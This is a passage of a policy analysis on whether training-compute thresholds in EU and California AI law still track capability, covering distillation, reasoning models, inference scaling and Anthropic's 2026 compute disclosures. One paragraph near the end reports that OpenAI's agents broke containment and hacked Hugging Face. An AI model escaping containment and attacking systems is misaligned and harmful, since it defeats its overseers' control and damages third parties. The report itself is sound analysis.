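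These principles give a total of 3.3 to 4.3 × 10^24 for R1's 32-billion-parameter student, almost the same as the European rule, but they count different models. They exclude the Qwen base model because it is open, and include V3 and R1 because DeepSeek trained them and V3 was only about a month old. For the smallest student, the principles would give a total at least 16 times higher than the European one, which is about 2 × 10^23.

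If all of a teacher's training operations counted towards its students' totals, every student of a teacher above the threshold would also be above it, even a model with 1.5 billion parameters that gets a third of science questions right. This would overstate a small student's capability, because in the formula of Busbridge and colleagues a student's loss depends on its own size and data as well as on the teacher. Leaving the teacher out would understate a strong student's capability. No single total works well for both, but Casper and colleagues also propose itemised reports, which would let a regulator see the operations for the student, the base model and the teacher separately.

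The hidden cost in their leading example appears to be small. They object that the widely quoted $6 million for DeepSeek-V3 leaves out R1, which supplied some of V3's post-training data. DeepSeek has since said that the released R1 cost $294,000 on top of the cost of V3's base model. If the earlier R1 model cost a similar amount, including it would raise the $6 million figure by about 5%.

Pistillo and Villalobos suggest two remedies. The first would cover every student whose teacher is above the threshold, released or not. It would not cover R1's students, because R1 is below 10^25. The second would lower the threshold for distilled models by the compute that distillation saves, which they estimate at up to a factor of ten. A threshold of 10^24 would cover three of R1's six students, those with 14, 32 and 70 billion parameters, if the base model's pretraining is counted.

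The evidence for the factor of ten is thin. It comes largely from students about ten times smaller than their teachers, and a smaller student does not necessarily match its teacher. In the only charted comparison at equal performance, the best distilled models needed 60% less compute, a factor of 2.5. That factor would put the lower threshold at 4 × 10^24, and only the Llama student would exceed it.

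No counting rule can cover some distillation, because no developer could trace the operations used to generate model-written text that ends up in its web data. DeepSeek says it trained V3's base model only on ordinary web pages and e-books, but found that some of the pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, which it had not added deliberately.

### Distilling a rival's closed model

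The main dispute in 2026 was over companies that distil a competitor's model without permission. In February Anthropic said that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax had prompted its Claude models more than 16 million times to improve their own models, and in June it accused Alibaba of the largest such campaign it knew of. *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), published by China's state-run Global Times, reports both accusations. A month later Anthropic argued that unauthorised distillation was helping Chinese rivals catch up quickly and called for tighter export controls, according to *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* (Seth, 2026).

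On 8 September several US agencies, including the National Security Agency, issued an advisory accusing six Chinese companies of extracting capabilities from American models. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that neither the advisory nor Anthropic's figures measure how much distillation has contributed to Chinese AI as a whole. Chen and Li's *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry called the accusations groundless, said distillation was common practice among developers everywhere, including American ones, and threatened countermeasures. A bill in Congress, the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, addresses the practice. In mid-November, Hansen's *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (2026) was still urging lawmakers to pass it, along with trade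 sanctions on the laboratories involved.

The training compute involved is small. If each of the 16 million answers were as long as the average example in R1's dataset, they would contain 86 billion tokens, 20 times as many as DeepSeek used for its students. Training a model with V3's 37 billion active parameters on all of them once would take 1.9 × 10^22 operations, or 0.2% of the European threshold.

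The operations that produced the answers are harder to count. The Commission's rule on private synthetic data includes them, but a company that queries a closed model does not know how many parameters (N) the model uses, so it cannot calculate the 2N operations per token. Casper and colleagues would accept an estimate based on the market price of computing. They would also set a separate threshold for cost, because an auditor can check what a developer paid for a rival's answers even if only the rival knows how many operations produced them.

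## OpenAI's o1 and o3: more computation when the model answers

DeepSeek-R1 and the models distilled from it write out long chains of reasoning, so each answer takes far more computation than an ordinary chatbot's reply. OpenAI introduced this approach with o1 in September 2024 and extended it with o3, released in April 2025. Letting a released model write more can improve its answers without adding to the computation that any threshold counts.

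### Learning to reason at length

A reasoning model starts as an ordinary pretrained language model. It writes several attempts at each of many problems with checkable answers, and each attempt includes a chain of thought (intermediate steps in plain text) before the final answer. A program or a second model scores the attempts, and training then adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring attempts more likely. According to OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), o1 learned in this way to correct its mistakes, break hard steps into simpler ones and try another approach when the current one failed.

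For a model with N active parameters, generating a token takes 2N operations and training on it takes 6N, so reinforcement learning on T tokens takes about 8NT. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale?* estimates that R1's reinforcement learning involved about 2 trillion tokens. With V3's 37 billion active parameters, that comes to 5.9 × 10^23 operations, almost a fifth of V3's pretraining compute.

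After release, the model needs only the 2N operations per token, but it writes many more tokens. For the 200-billion-parameter model from earlier examples, a direct answer of 500 tokens takes 2 × 10^14 operations, and one 30 times as long takes 6 × 10^15. Two billion of the longer answers would take 1.2 × 10^25 operations, as many as training the model on 10 trillion tokens. A single answer takes very little computation by comparison, so someone who needs only a few good answers can use many times more computation on each.

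OpenAI published two charts showing that o1's accuracy on AIME, the school mathematics competition, rises with reinforcement-learning compute and with inference compute. Both compute axes are logarithmic, so each further step in accuracy requires multiplying the compute. Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford, compares the slopes in *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025). By his reading, 100 times as much inference raised accuracy from about 20% to 80%, while 100 times as much reinforcement learning raised it only from 33% to 66%, so reinforcement learning would need 10,000 times as much compute to match the gain from 100 times as much inference. OpenAI left the numbers off the compute axes, so his reading depends on their apparent span. For o3, OpenAI (2025) reports a further tenfold increase in both kinds of compute.

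A developer can also have the model try the same problem many times. On the 2024 AIME, o1 solved 74% of the problems with one attempt each, 83% when OpenAI took the most common of 64 answers, and 93% when a learned scoring function chose from 1,000 answers. A version with extra training in programming scored 213 points on the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics with 50 submissions per problem, and 362, above the gold-medal threshold, with 10,000. Making that many attempts helps only when something can pick out the correct one, as the contest's grader did.

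### What o1 gained over GPT-4o

OpenAI probably developed o1 from GPT-4o, though the company has not confirmed this. An article Epoch AI wrote with Google DeepMind's policy staff compares GPT-4o with o1-high, which is o1 at its highest reasoning setting. The score rose from 48% to 77% on GPQA Diamond, a selection of the GPQA science questions, and from 50% to 95% on MATH Level 5, the hardest problems in a collection of competition mathematics. Epoch AI's best guess is that the reasoning training took less than 10% of GPT-4o's pretraining compute. Using the same amount of compute for more pretraining would have barely changed the scores.

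Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* converts such gains into training compute. The researchers fitted an S-shaped curve to the pretraining compute and scores of OpenAI's GPT models. They found the compute at which the curve reaches o1's score and divided it by GPT-4o's compute. The result was about nine on GPQA Diamond. Estimates for other tests and pairs of models ranged from 1 to 100, with a central value of about ten.

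If a developer pretrains a model with 5 × 10^24 operations and adds 10% for reasoning training, the total is 5.5 × 10^24, well below the European threshold. With a ninefold gain, the model would answer science questions about as well as a non-reasoning model trained with 4.5 × 10^25 operations. The gain depends on the task. Epoch AI found essentially no gain on about a tenth of the benchmarks it checked, and small gains in creative writing and in working out a photograph's location.

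Some of the gain comes from the reinforcement learning itself and some from the longer answers it makes possible. Epoch AI compared Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without extended reasoning and attributed about half of the gain to each source. Ord attributes most of the gain in the first reasoning models to longer chains of thought, which were about 30 times as long in one example. On either estimate, about half or more of the improvement depended on computation done when the model answers, which no threshold counts. Thresholds do count the reinforcement learning, but it added only a few per cent to total training compute.

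### How much inference replaces how much training

In 2023, Pablo Villalobos and David Atkinson made an early general estimate of the tradeoff between training and inference compute. They examined five techniques, including chains of thought, repeated sampling and searching through possible moves. Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* quotes their rule of thumb that each technique can save around one order of magnitude of compute in either training or inference by increasing the other by somewhat more than one order of magnitude.

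Pistillo and Villalobos restated these findings for lawmakers. In general, two to three orders of magnitude more inference replace about two orders of training, after which capabilities usually level off. In mathematics and programming the range is wider, with five to six orders of inference replacing three to four of training, because a developer can generate many solutions and check them cheaply. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), Ord's first essay on the subject, suggests a single formula:

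effective orders of magnitude = orders of pretraining + 0.7 × orders of inference

Under the formula, a hundredfold increase in inference compute (two orders of magnitude) is equivalent to a 25-fold increase in pretraining compute (1.4 orders of magnitude).

These estimates largely predate reasoning models. In *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (August 2026), Ruiloba Portilla tested the exchange on newer models. The work was part of a fellowship at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which advocates an international halt to the development of superintelligence. Ruiloba Portilla combined Epoch AI's estimates of training compute with benchmark results and token counts from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Ruiloba Portilla grouped the models by training compute, in half-order-of-magnitude steps from 10^22 to 10^27, and sorted each group's results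 into eight bands by tokens written, then drew a curve for each group through the average of the ten best scores in each band.

Models with more training compute scored higher at every token budget. To reach 70% on GPQA Diamond, models trained with about 10^25 operations needed 111,300 tokens for the whole test, and models trained with about 10^24 needed 1.6 million. Ruiloba Portilla reports this difference as 1.4 orders of magnitude, which would be a factor of 25, but 1.6 million is 14 times 111,300, or 1.16 orders of magnitude. The published figure appears to be a slip, and it overstates how much extra inference is needed to make up for less training.

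| Estimate | Increase in inference | Equivalent increase in training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Villalobos and Atkinson, one technique | Somewhat over 10× | 10× |
| Pistillo and Villalobos, most tasks | 100× to 1,000× | About 100× |
| Pistillo and Villalobos, mathematics and programming | 100,000× to 1,000,000× | 1,000× to 10,000× |
| Ord's formula | 10× | 5× |
| Ruiloba Portilla, as published | 25× | 10× |
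| Ruiloba Portilla, from the token counts | 14× | 10× |

The estimates agree fairly well on the rate of exchange. The range over which the exchange holds matters more, because a good rate is little help to a developer once further tokens stop improving results. Ruiloba Portilla found that scores levelled off beyond a certain number of tokens for models from every half-year period. The number of tokens at which scores peaked generally rose over time, but the gain per token showed no consistent trend.

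The plateaus are weaker evidence of a limit than they appear. Each point on a curve averages the best of the models in that band, so a flat stretch does not prove that any single model had stopped improving. Scores also have to flatten as they approach 100%. The data cover only single runs of a benchmark. The largest increases in inference come from repeated sampling and filtering, which Ruiloba Portilla leaves for further study.

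A comparison of two OpenAI models avoids some of these problems. OpenAI released gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b on the same day, and Epoch AI estimates that training them took 5.5 × 10^23 and 4.9 × 10^24 operations, a ninefold difference. The larger model scored higher at every token budget. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, it gained 5.15 times as much as the smaller one from the same proportional increase in tokens. The smaller model gained more on tau2-bench, which tests how well a model uses software tools to serve customers.

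Ruiloba Portilla concludes that larger models benefit more from long reasoning on harder tasks. If so, extra inference widens the gap between small and large models on hard tasks, and small models can catch up only on easier ones. That would support using a training-compute threshold. But each model's slope comes from only two points, the low and high reasoning settings.

The wider analysis also has little data. Few models have both results at several token budgets and a known training total, and for most closed models the total is an estimate with a wide margin of error. Most of the benchmarks test science, mathematics and other subjects with checkable answers. Tokens are also an imperfect measure of inference compute, because the number of operations per token varies between models.

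### Matching a 10^25 model with a 10^24 one

The exchange looks even more favorable when the tokens are converted into operations. Suppose both models are dense and were trained on 20 tokens per parameter, the rule of thumb from Hoffmann and colleagues. Training a model with N parameters then takes 6 × N × 20N = 120N² operations, so N can be calculated from each training budget.

| | Smaller model | Larger model |
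|---|---|---|
| Training compute (FLOP) | 10^24 | 10^25 |
| Parameters | 91 billion | 289 billion |
| Training tokens | 1.8 trillion | 5.8 trillion |
| Tokens written to score 70% on GPQA Diamond | 1.6 million | 111,300 |
| Inference compute for the test (FLOP) | 2.9 × 10^17 | 6.4 × 10^16 |

The smaller model writes 14 times as many tokens, but each token takes less than a third as many operations, so the test requires about 4.5 times as much inference compute. If the token count instead rose by the published 1.4 orders of magnitude, or about 25 times, the smaller model would write 2.8 million tokens and use about eight times as much compute.

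Training the smaller model saves 9 × 10^24 operations. If each of the 198 questions in GPQA Diamond appears once, the smaller model uses about 1.2 × 10^15 more operations per question, so the saving in training covers nearly 8 billion questions. A company with hundreds of millions of users could reach that number within weeks and would do better to train the larger model. For a group that needs answers to a few thousand difficult questions, the smaller model needs far less computation in total, and its training uses a tenth of the European threshold.

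### Ord's first argument: more inference at deployment

In the February 2025 essay, Ord wrote that a model trained with 10^24 operations might use 10,000 times more inference and perform like one trained with 10^27. The formula gives 24 + 0.7 × 4 = 26.8 orders of magnitude, or 6 × 10^26 operations, which is above both the American and European thresholds. Ord warned that this "threatens to break this entire approach" of using training-compute thresholds.

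By October, Ord (2025) had softened the conclusion in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, a version for the Centre for the Governance of AI. He writes that the shift to inference "complicates" thresholds but does not necessarily mean governments should abandon them. The most capable models are still likely to need a lot of training compute, because they benefit from extra inference too.

Ord's evidence that inference compute can usefully be increased this much includes o3's results on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles. OpenAI ran o3 with 10,000 times as much compute as its smallest reasoning model, o1-mini, and the scores had not levelled off. But o3 and o1-mini are different models with different training, so the result does not show that one model can make use of a 10,000-fold increase. If Pistillo and Villalobos are right that most capabilities level off once extra inference has matched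 about a 100-fold increase in training compute, Ord's model would perform like one trained with 10^26 operations rather than 10^27, and 10^26 is still ten times the European threshold.

DeepSeek-R1 reasons well enough to compete with a leading closed model, though its training compute is below the 10^25 threshold. Caparelli Piochi, in *The Inference Gap* (2026), notes that it matched o1's reported performance with about 3.5 × 10^24 training operations. With Epoch AI's estimate for the reinforcement learning, the total is about 3.9 × 10^24. R1 owes its performance to its reinforcement learning and sparse design as well as to its long answers.

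Using more computation on each answer limits how widely people can use a model. Ord points out that with 100 times as much inference per task, the same chips can run only a hundredth as many copies. This would slow a powerful model's effects on the economy, but it offers little protection against a person who wants help with a single biological weapon, because a few answers might be enough, even if each takes a lot of computation.

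Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reported in November 2026 that inference capacity for AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while compute capacity had grown 2.6-fold.

Ruiloba Portilla considers Ord's first argument weakened because the benefit of inference compute depends on training compute and levels off. That seems right for ordinary tasks. It is less convincing for tasks where a program can check each attempt, such as breaking into a computer system, where an attempt either works or fails. A small model can keep trying at such tasks, and the wider range that Pistillo and Villalobos give for mathematics and programming is more relevant to them.

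### Ord's second argument: inference that produces training data

A developer can also use extra inference before release to make a better model. In iterated distillation and amplification, the developer has a model reason at length, trains a new version to give equally good answers without the long reasoning, and repeats the process with the new version. Ord thinks this could be a form of recursive self-improvement, in which each model is used to build a stronger one.

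AlphaGo Zero, the Go system whose search computation the European rule would count, worked this way. In each round, it played 25,000 games against itself, searching through possible moves to play better than its network could alone. Training then brought the network's own choices closer to those the search had found. After 29 million games, or about 1,160 rounds, the system had an estimated rating of 5,185, compared with the low 3,000s for the best human players. Without search, the final network reached 3,055, the level of a professional.

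It is harder to tell whether this method works for language models, because many uses of language have no measure of success as reliable as winning a game of Go. Ord wrote in October 2025 that no laboratory was known to have used it successfully on language models, and suggested that it might level off early or work only in areas such as mathematics and programming. Press reports suggested that OpenAI had used o1's output to train o3, which would be one round of the process.

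Ruiloba Portilla looked for conditions that would make the loop affordable. Models have been shrinking by a factor of 0.58 a year relative to the size that gives the lowest loss for a given training budget, and this makes each token cheaper to generate. The cost of running a standard set of benchmarks at a given score has fallen by a median factor of 73 a year. These trends are consistent with developers generating huge amounts of reasoning as training data, but they would also occur if developers only wanted to serve customers more cheaply.

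The European count includes most of the computation in such a loop. Pretraining the hypothetical 200-billion-parameter model on 4 trillion tokens takes 4.8 × 10^24 operations. In each round, the model makes 64 attempts at each of 10 million problems, using 10,000 tokens per attempt. Generating the attempts takes 2.56 × 10^24 operations, and training on one correct solution per problem takes another 1.2 × 10^23. After two rounds, the total is 1.02 × 10^25, just above the threshold. If the rule counted only training, the total would be 5.0 × 10^24.

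Unlike inference at deployment, iterated distillation could therefore weaken a threshold even if all its operations are counted. It could make those operations more productive, so that a model becomes dangerous before it reaches 10^25. Ord thinks perhaps the most important implication is that such a loop could speed up progress towards artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with the full range of human abilities. A developer could also improve a model many times in-house before any outsider learned of it, because the European duties, as Ord describes them, apply only when a company puts the model on the EU market. *Beyond Training* cites a different legal reading, by Matteo Pistillo, under which the Act covers internal use with only narrow exceptions. It adds that nobody has worked out how the duties would apply to such use in practice.

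### How much reinforcement learning adds to the total

The table gives Epoch AI's estimates of the compute that developers used for reinforcement learning, except for Grok 4, where the figure is Ord's.

| Model | Reinforcement-learning compute (FLOP) | Compared with pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-reasoning (Microsoft) | 4 × 10^19 | Under 0.01% |
| Llama-Nemotron Ultra (Nvidia) | 1.5 × 10^23 | About 0.4% |
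| DeepSeek-R1 | 6 × 10^23 | About 20% |
| o1 | Undisclosed | Probably under 10% |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | About 10^26 | Roughly equal |

The first two models needed little reinforcement learning partly because their developers had already fine-tuned them on reasoning written by other models. Grok 4, from July 2025, used far more. Palazzolo reports in *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning* that xAI used ten times as much compute for reinforcement learning as it had for Grok 3. A chart in xAI's launch video suggested that reinforcement learning now used as much compute as pretraining.

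Grok 4's total is uncertain because xAI's statements were vague. Epoch AI estimates that training took 246 million hours on H100 chips. If half of those hours went to reinforcement learning, the chips could have performed at most 4.4 × 10^26 operations in that stage, at their peak BF16 rate. Utilisation is lower than in pretraining, because chips are usually waiting much of the time while a model generates tokens one by one. At 10% to 40% of peak, the stage would have used between 4.4 × 10^25 and 1.8 × 10^26 operations. Ord's figure of 10^26 is within this range, and even the low end is more than four times the European threshold.

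The laws treat this compute as training. The European Commission counts both generating the attempts and learning from them, and California's SB 53 expressly includes reinforcement learning in its total. The former US executive order also covered post-training, according to Epoch AI, but not synthetic data generation. The European count excludes training reward models, which can take a lot of computation. Developers may generate millions of answers to build a reward model. OpenAI researchers credited a reward model and a "universal verifier" for their gold-medal result at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad.

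Epoch AI expects a simple sum of pretraining and reinforcement learning compute to become a worse guide to capability if each operation in reinforcement learning keeps adding much more capability than one in pretraining. An early version of R1 improved from 10% to 71% on AIME over 8,000 steps of reinforcement learning, which used a fifth as much compute as the base model's pretraining.

Ord thinks that developers have already made most of the gains that require little extra compute. When reinforcement learning uses 1% as much compute as pretraining, increasing it tenfold raises the total by only about 9%. Once the two stages use equal amounts, a tenfold increase in reinforcement learning multiplies the total by 5.5. Ord estimates that reinforcement learning compute would need to grow a million-fold to bring as large an improvement as the step from one GPT generation to the next.

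If Ord is right, the threshold misses the early gains from reinforcement learning but not the later ones, because the later gains require so many more operations that the model would cross the threshold. However, the estimate is based on a few charts from one company, and better training methods could change it. Newer models also don't always use more training compute. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't* attributes GPT-5's lower total to OpenAI's turn towards post-training, and predicts that the next generation will reverse the decline.

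### Adding inference to the count

Pistillo and Villalobos propose converting unusually high inference compute into an equivalent amount of training compute and adding it to the total. In their example, a model trained with 10^24 operations would normally use 10^11 operations per request, but its developer uses 10^15. They describe the excess as three orders of magnitude, although it is four, and treat it as equivalent to two orders of magnitude of training compute. The model would then count as 10^26 operations and exceed the European threshold.

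The example's figure of 10^11 operations for a normal request is far too low. A dense model trained with 10^24 operations at 20 tokens per parameter uses 1.8 × 10^11 operations to generate a single token, so the figure covers only about half a token. An ordinary reply of 500 tokens takes 9 × 10^13 operations, almost three orders of magnitude more. Under the proposal's rate for converting inference compute into training compute, a chatbot that gave such replies would already count as a 10^26 model. A usable rule would have to define the length of a normal answer in tokens and specify how much each kind of task benefits from additional tokens.

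The February 2025 essay raises a more basic objection. A training threshold regulates a dangerous object, whereas a threshold that included inference would depend on how someone used it. The same model could be below the threshold for one customer and above it for another. With open weights, the developer would not know whether a user had crossed it. Adding up all the inference a model ever performs would be no better, because a harmless but popular chatbot would eventually exceed any threshold.

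### A lower line for reasoning models

Ord suggests keeping the threshold at 10^26 operations of pretraining and adding a lower one, such as 10^24, for models whose post-training lets them benefit from long reasoning. Both thresholds would still apply to the model itself, and the lower one would cover R1 and the three largest models distilled from it. Epoch AI's central estimate of a tenfold gain would support a smaller reduction, from 10^26 to 10^25 for the American threshold or from 10^25 to 10^24 for the European one.

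Deciding which models have had the relevant post-training is difficult. Muennighoff and colleagues turned a general-purpose model into a reasoning model with a 26-minute fine-tuning run. Pretraining the base model took about 3.5 × 10^24 operations, so this short run would have made it subject to the rule. Anyone who downloads open weights can do the same, and the European one-third test would not make that person the provider of a new model. If nearly every developer now trains its large models to reason, lawmakers would get the same result by lowering the threshold to 10^24 operations for all models.

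MIRI's proposed international agreement instead sets a separate limit for post-training. As Ruiloba Portilla describes it, the agreement would prohibit training runs above 10^24 operations and post-training runs above 10^23. R1 and Llama-Nemotron Ultra would exceed the post-training limit. Phi-4-reasoning and all the models distilled from R1 would fall below it, because learning from another model's reasoning takes so few operations.

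### Duties when a company runs the model

Caparelli Piochi would keep the count of training compute as it is and regulate how companies deploy reasoning models. A provider would declare the largest reasoning budget that a user can set for one call to the model, and test for dangerous capabilities at that budget. In high-risk applications, it would also keep the full chains of thought for auditors. All three duties could go into technical annexes to the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which sets out how providers can meet the Act's requirements.

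Testing at the largest budget is the most useful of these, because a test with short answers can miss abilities that appear only with long ones. According to Ord, the Code already requires providers of the most advanced models to take inference compute into account. But those requirements apply only to models that the Commission classifies as posing systemic risk. They would improve the testing of models trained with more than 10^25 operations, but would not help identify a capable model below that threshold. The Commission could designate such a model based on its capabilities, but California's law provides no equivalent power.

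A limit per call also does little to limit the total computation of agents, which may call a model hundreds of times to complete one task. When people run open weights on their own chips, the provider cannot enforce a budget or keep logs, so Caparelli Piochi would accept a disclosure in the model's documentation instead. Even complete logs have limited value, because a written chain of thought does not always reflect what determined the answer.

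*Beyond Training* assesses twenty ways to monitor, verify or restrict inference. Major providers already use the basic technology for fifteen of them commercially, though not always in a form reliable enough for a regulator. For example, cloud companies could check the identity of customers who buy inference, as others have proposed for customers who rent training clusters. But they would have to do so for huge numbers of small, automated requests, and examining individual requests would intrude on users' privacy. The paper rates none of the twenty as adequate against a state that runs the model itself and has the skill to evade controls.

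## The Claude models of 2026: frontier capability below 10^26

Anyone can estimate the training compute of DeepSeek-V3 or Kimi K2, because their developers published the parameter and token counts. The leading closed developers publish neither. On 4 December 2026, however, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 took less than 10^26 operations to train, and that some took considerably less, according to the Chinese news article *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (IT之家, 2026). The models below 10^26 include some that advanced the frontier of AI capability, which are the kind California and New York meant to pick out when they chose that threshold.

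McCandlish and Jared Kaplan, now Anthropic's chief science officer, are listed first on the 2020 paper that tied a model's loss to its training compute. Kaplan gave his explanation the same day in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He attributes most of the recent growth in capability to better training methods, according to the technology outlet 机器之心's summary in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). Kaplan thinks a developer could stay at the frontier without any single run above 10^26, even if it put no limit on the pace of its own research. He still regards compute as perhaps the most important resource in AI development, because experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning use so much of it.

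### What the figure includes

*backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that McCandlish later clarified that Anthropic's figure includes reinforcement learning and other post-training. The figure therefore can't be explained by Anthropic counting only pretraining.

Anthropic has also not said which models fall below 10^26, how far below they are, or whether the figure includes the compute used to generate synthetic data. Including that compute could put a model over the threshold. If training took 7 × 10^25 operations and generating private training text took another 4 × 10^25, the total under the European Commission's method would be 1.1 × 10^26.

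It is also unclear how Anthropic counts the compute for a model it trains in stages. California's SB 53 adds the compute used for later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material changes to that of the original run. A model that took 8 × 10^25 operations at first and 3 × 10^25 in later rounds would therefore exceed California's threshold, although neither stage would alone. Vladimir Nesov, a LessWrong commenter who estimates the size of closed models, suspects that Anthropic and OpenAI now improve existing models in this way.

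"Most" allows for important exceptions, because small models such as Claude Haiku 5.5 count towards a majority as much as the flagships do. In a reply to backslashN, Nesov guesses that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, used more than 10^26 operations, and that Opus 5.5 probably did too. That would leave Opus 4.5 to 4.8 and possibly Opus 5 below the threshold. If Nesov is right, SB 53 covers Anthropic's best released model, Fable 5.2, and the models it misses led the field for a time but have since fallen behind. McCandlish's statement is compatible with Nesov's guess, but it does not cover the stronger models that Anthropic uses internally and has not released.

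### How far off the outside estimates were

In 2025, Anthropic told the writer Ethan Mollick that Claude 3.7 Sonnet would not count as a 10^26 model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, in a remark quoted on Willison's blog. It added that future models would be much bigger. At the H100 prices used earlier, $30 million buys about 2.2 × 10^25 operations in BF16 or 4.3 × 10^25 in FP8. If training compute grew at the usual four- to fivefold a year, a successor would have needed roughly 10^26 to 2 × 10^26 operations by early 2026, so it was reasonable to expect most of the new models to cross the threshold.

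Nesov had expected exactly that. Nesov's earlier estimate for the Opus 4 models was 650 billion active parameters and 120 training tokens for each of them, which gives

6 × 650 × 10^9 × (120 × 650 × 10^9) = 3.0 × 10^26

After the disclosure, Nesov changed the guess to 450 billion active parameters and 60 training tokens per active parameter, or 7.3 × 10^25 operations. The revision also assumes 25,000 H100s instead of 50,000, and training in BF16 instead of FP8. BF16 runs at half the speed of FP8, so these two changes together cut the number of operations performed in the same time to a quarter.

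The researcher Ryan Greenblatt instead started from Anthropic's total supply of chips and guessed that Mythos took about 10^27 operations. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* quotes this figure but notes that no reliable compute estimates for recent models were available. Greenblatt's method depends on the share of a company's chips that goes into a single run. Kaplan's point about experiments and synthetic data suggests that this share is smaller than outsiders assumed. Still, Mythos may be one of the exceptions, so the disclosure does not refute Greenblatt's figure.

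| Model | Basis of the estimate | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | $30 million at H100 prices | 2 to 4 × 10^25 |
| Opus 4 models | Nesov, before the disclosure | 3 × 10^26 |
| Opus 4 models | Nesov, after the disclosure | 7 × 10^25 |
| Fable 5 | Nesov's working assumption | 3 × 10^26 |
| Mythos | Greenblatt, from Anthropic's chip supply | 10^27 |

If Nesov's revised figure is correct, a regulator relying on such estimates would have put the Opus 4 models on the wrong side of California's threshold.

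### What SB 53 requires of a company with models on both sides

SB 53 applies its revenue test only to developers that meet its compute test. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations, as the National Law Review explains. A frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year is a large frontier developer and has heavier duties. A company that earned $50 billion from models trained with 9 × 10^25 operations each would have no duties under these definitions.

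Anthropic remains a frontier developer as long as it has trained one Claude model past the threshold, released or not, or has started a run large enough to cross it. Nesov guesses that Anthropic's next large pretraining run, which the company has postponed to January 2027, will take 1.5 × 10^27 operations.

But the larger model does not bring the smaller ones under the law, because the law's duties all concern models above 10^26. Large frontier developers must publish a safety framework, review it every year, and publish a transparency report before they deploy a new or substantially modified frontier model (National Law Review). They must also assess the catastrophic risk from internal use of their frontier models, by default every three months (analysis for the California Legislature). Frontier developers of any size must report critical safety incidents within fifteen days, or within 24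 hours if the public is in imminent danger (Brookings, *What is California's AI safety law*).

Suppose a company releases a model trained with 3 × 10^26 operations and, six months later, a more capable one trained with 7 × 10^25. It has to publish a transparency report on the weaker model but not on the stronger one. The same problem will arise in New York once the RAISE Act takes effect. The problem is smaller in Europe because both models exceed 10^25 operations.

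California's legislature chose this narrow scope deliberately. An analysis for the California Assembly lists amendments that excluded foundation models below the compute threshold and raised the revenue figure from $100 million to $500 million. Another amendment replaced the attorney general's power to adjust the scope by regulation with a yearly report to the legislature. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) warned at the time that more efficient training could put more capable and riskier models below 10^26, and said the law addresses this through the yearly report.

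Earlier in 2026, OpenAI's agents broke containment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. McCandlish says SB 53 did not cover the incident because the law relies on the 10^26 threshold. According to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026), the state said the incident did not meet the law's reporting threshold, which could equally refer to the amount of harm. The law treats a loss of control as a critical incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. Lowering the compute threshold would not change that condition, and Anthropic's own proposal for federal rules keeps it.

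### Anthropic's proposal of 10^25

McCandlish says that Anthropic described 10^26 as a starting point when it supported SB 53. In June 2026 the company asked for a lower threshold in US federal law. The framework in Anthropic (2026) would impose duties on developers that train models with more than 10^25 operations and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development.

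Such a developer would test whether its models could contribute to biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and automated AI research. It would publish the results and engage an independent evaluator. Its six-monthly risk report would cover every model it offers to outside users and any substantially riskier model it uses internally. This closes part of the gap in California's law, because a single run above the threshold would bring all the company's public models into the report.

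The two sets of rules treat the following invented companies differently. All of their revenue comes from AI.

| Company | Largest run (FLOP) | Revenue | AI research spending | SB 53 | Anthropic's proposal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large and efficient | 7 × 10^25 | $10 billion | $5 billion | No duties | Full duties |
| Well-funded newcomer | 2 × 10^26 | $100 million | $600 million | Basic duties | No duties |
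| Small developer | 3 × 10^25 | $50 million | $100 million | No duties | No duties |

Anthropic's version therefore covers models trained with less compute but exempts the newcomer, even though its model took nearly three times as many training operations as the efficient company's. If progress comes mostly from better methods, the experiments that produce them matter more than the final run. The research-spending test captures those experiments, which a count of training operations leaves out, but it misses a follower that copies published methods cheaply.

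The compute condition hardly affects which model developers the proposal covers. On the assumptions used earlier, a run of 10^25 operations costs between $3 million and $14 million, around 1% of the research-spending figure. Nearly any company that spends $1 billion a year on developing large models will have done a run of that size. The condition mainly excludes companies that earn a lot from AI but train only small models, such as sellers of applications built on another company's model.

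The Next Web expected the criteria to cover Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and possibly Meta (*Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*). McCandlish argues that the lower threshold might affect Anthropic more than most of its rivals, because Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently and would therefore have more models between 10^25 and 10^26. He acknowledges that Anthropic does not know its rivals' totals.

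### Sacks's objection

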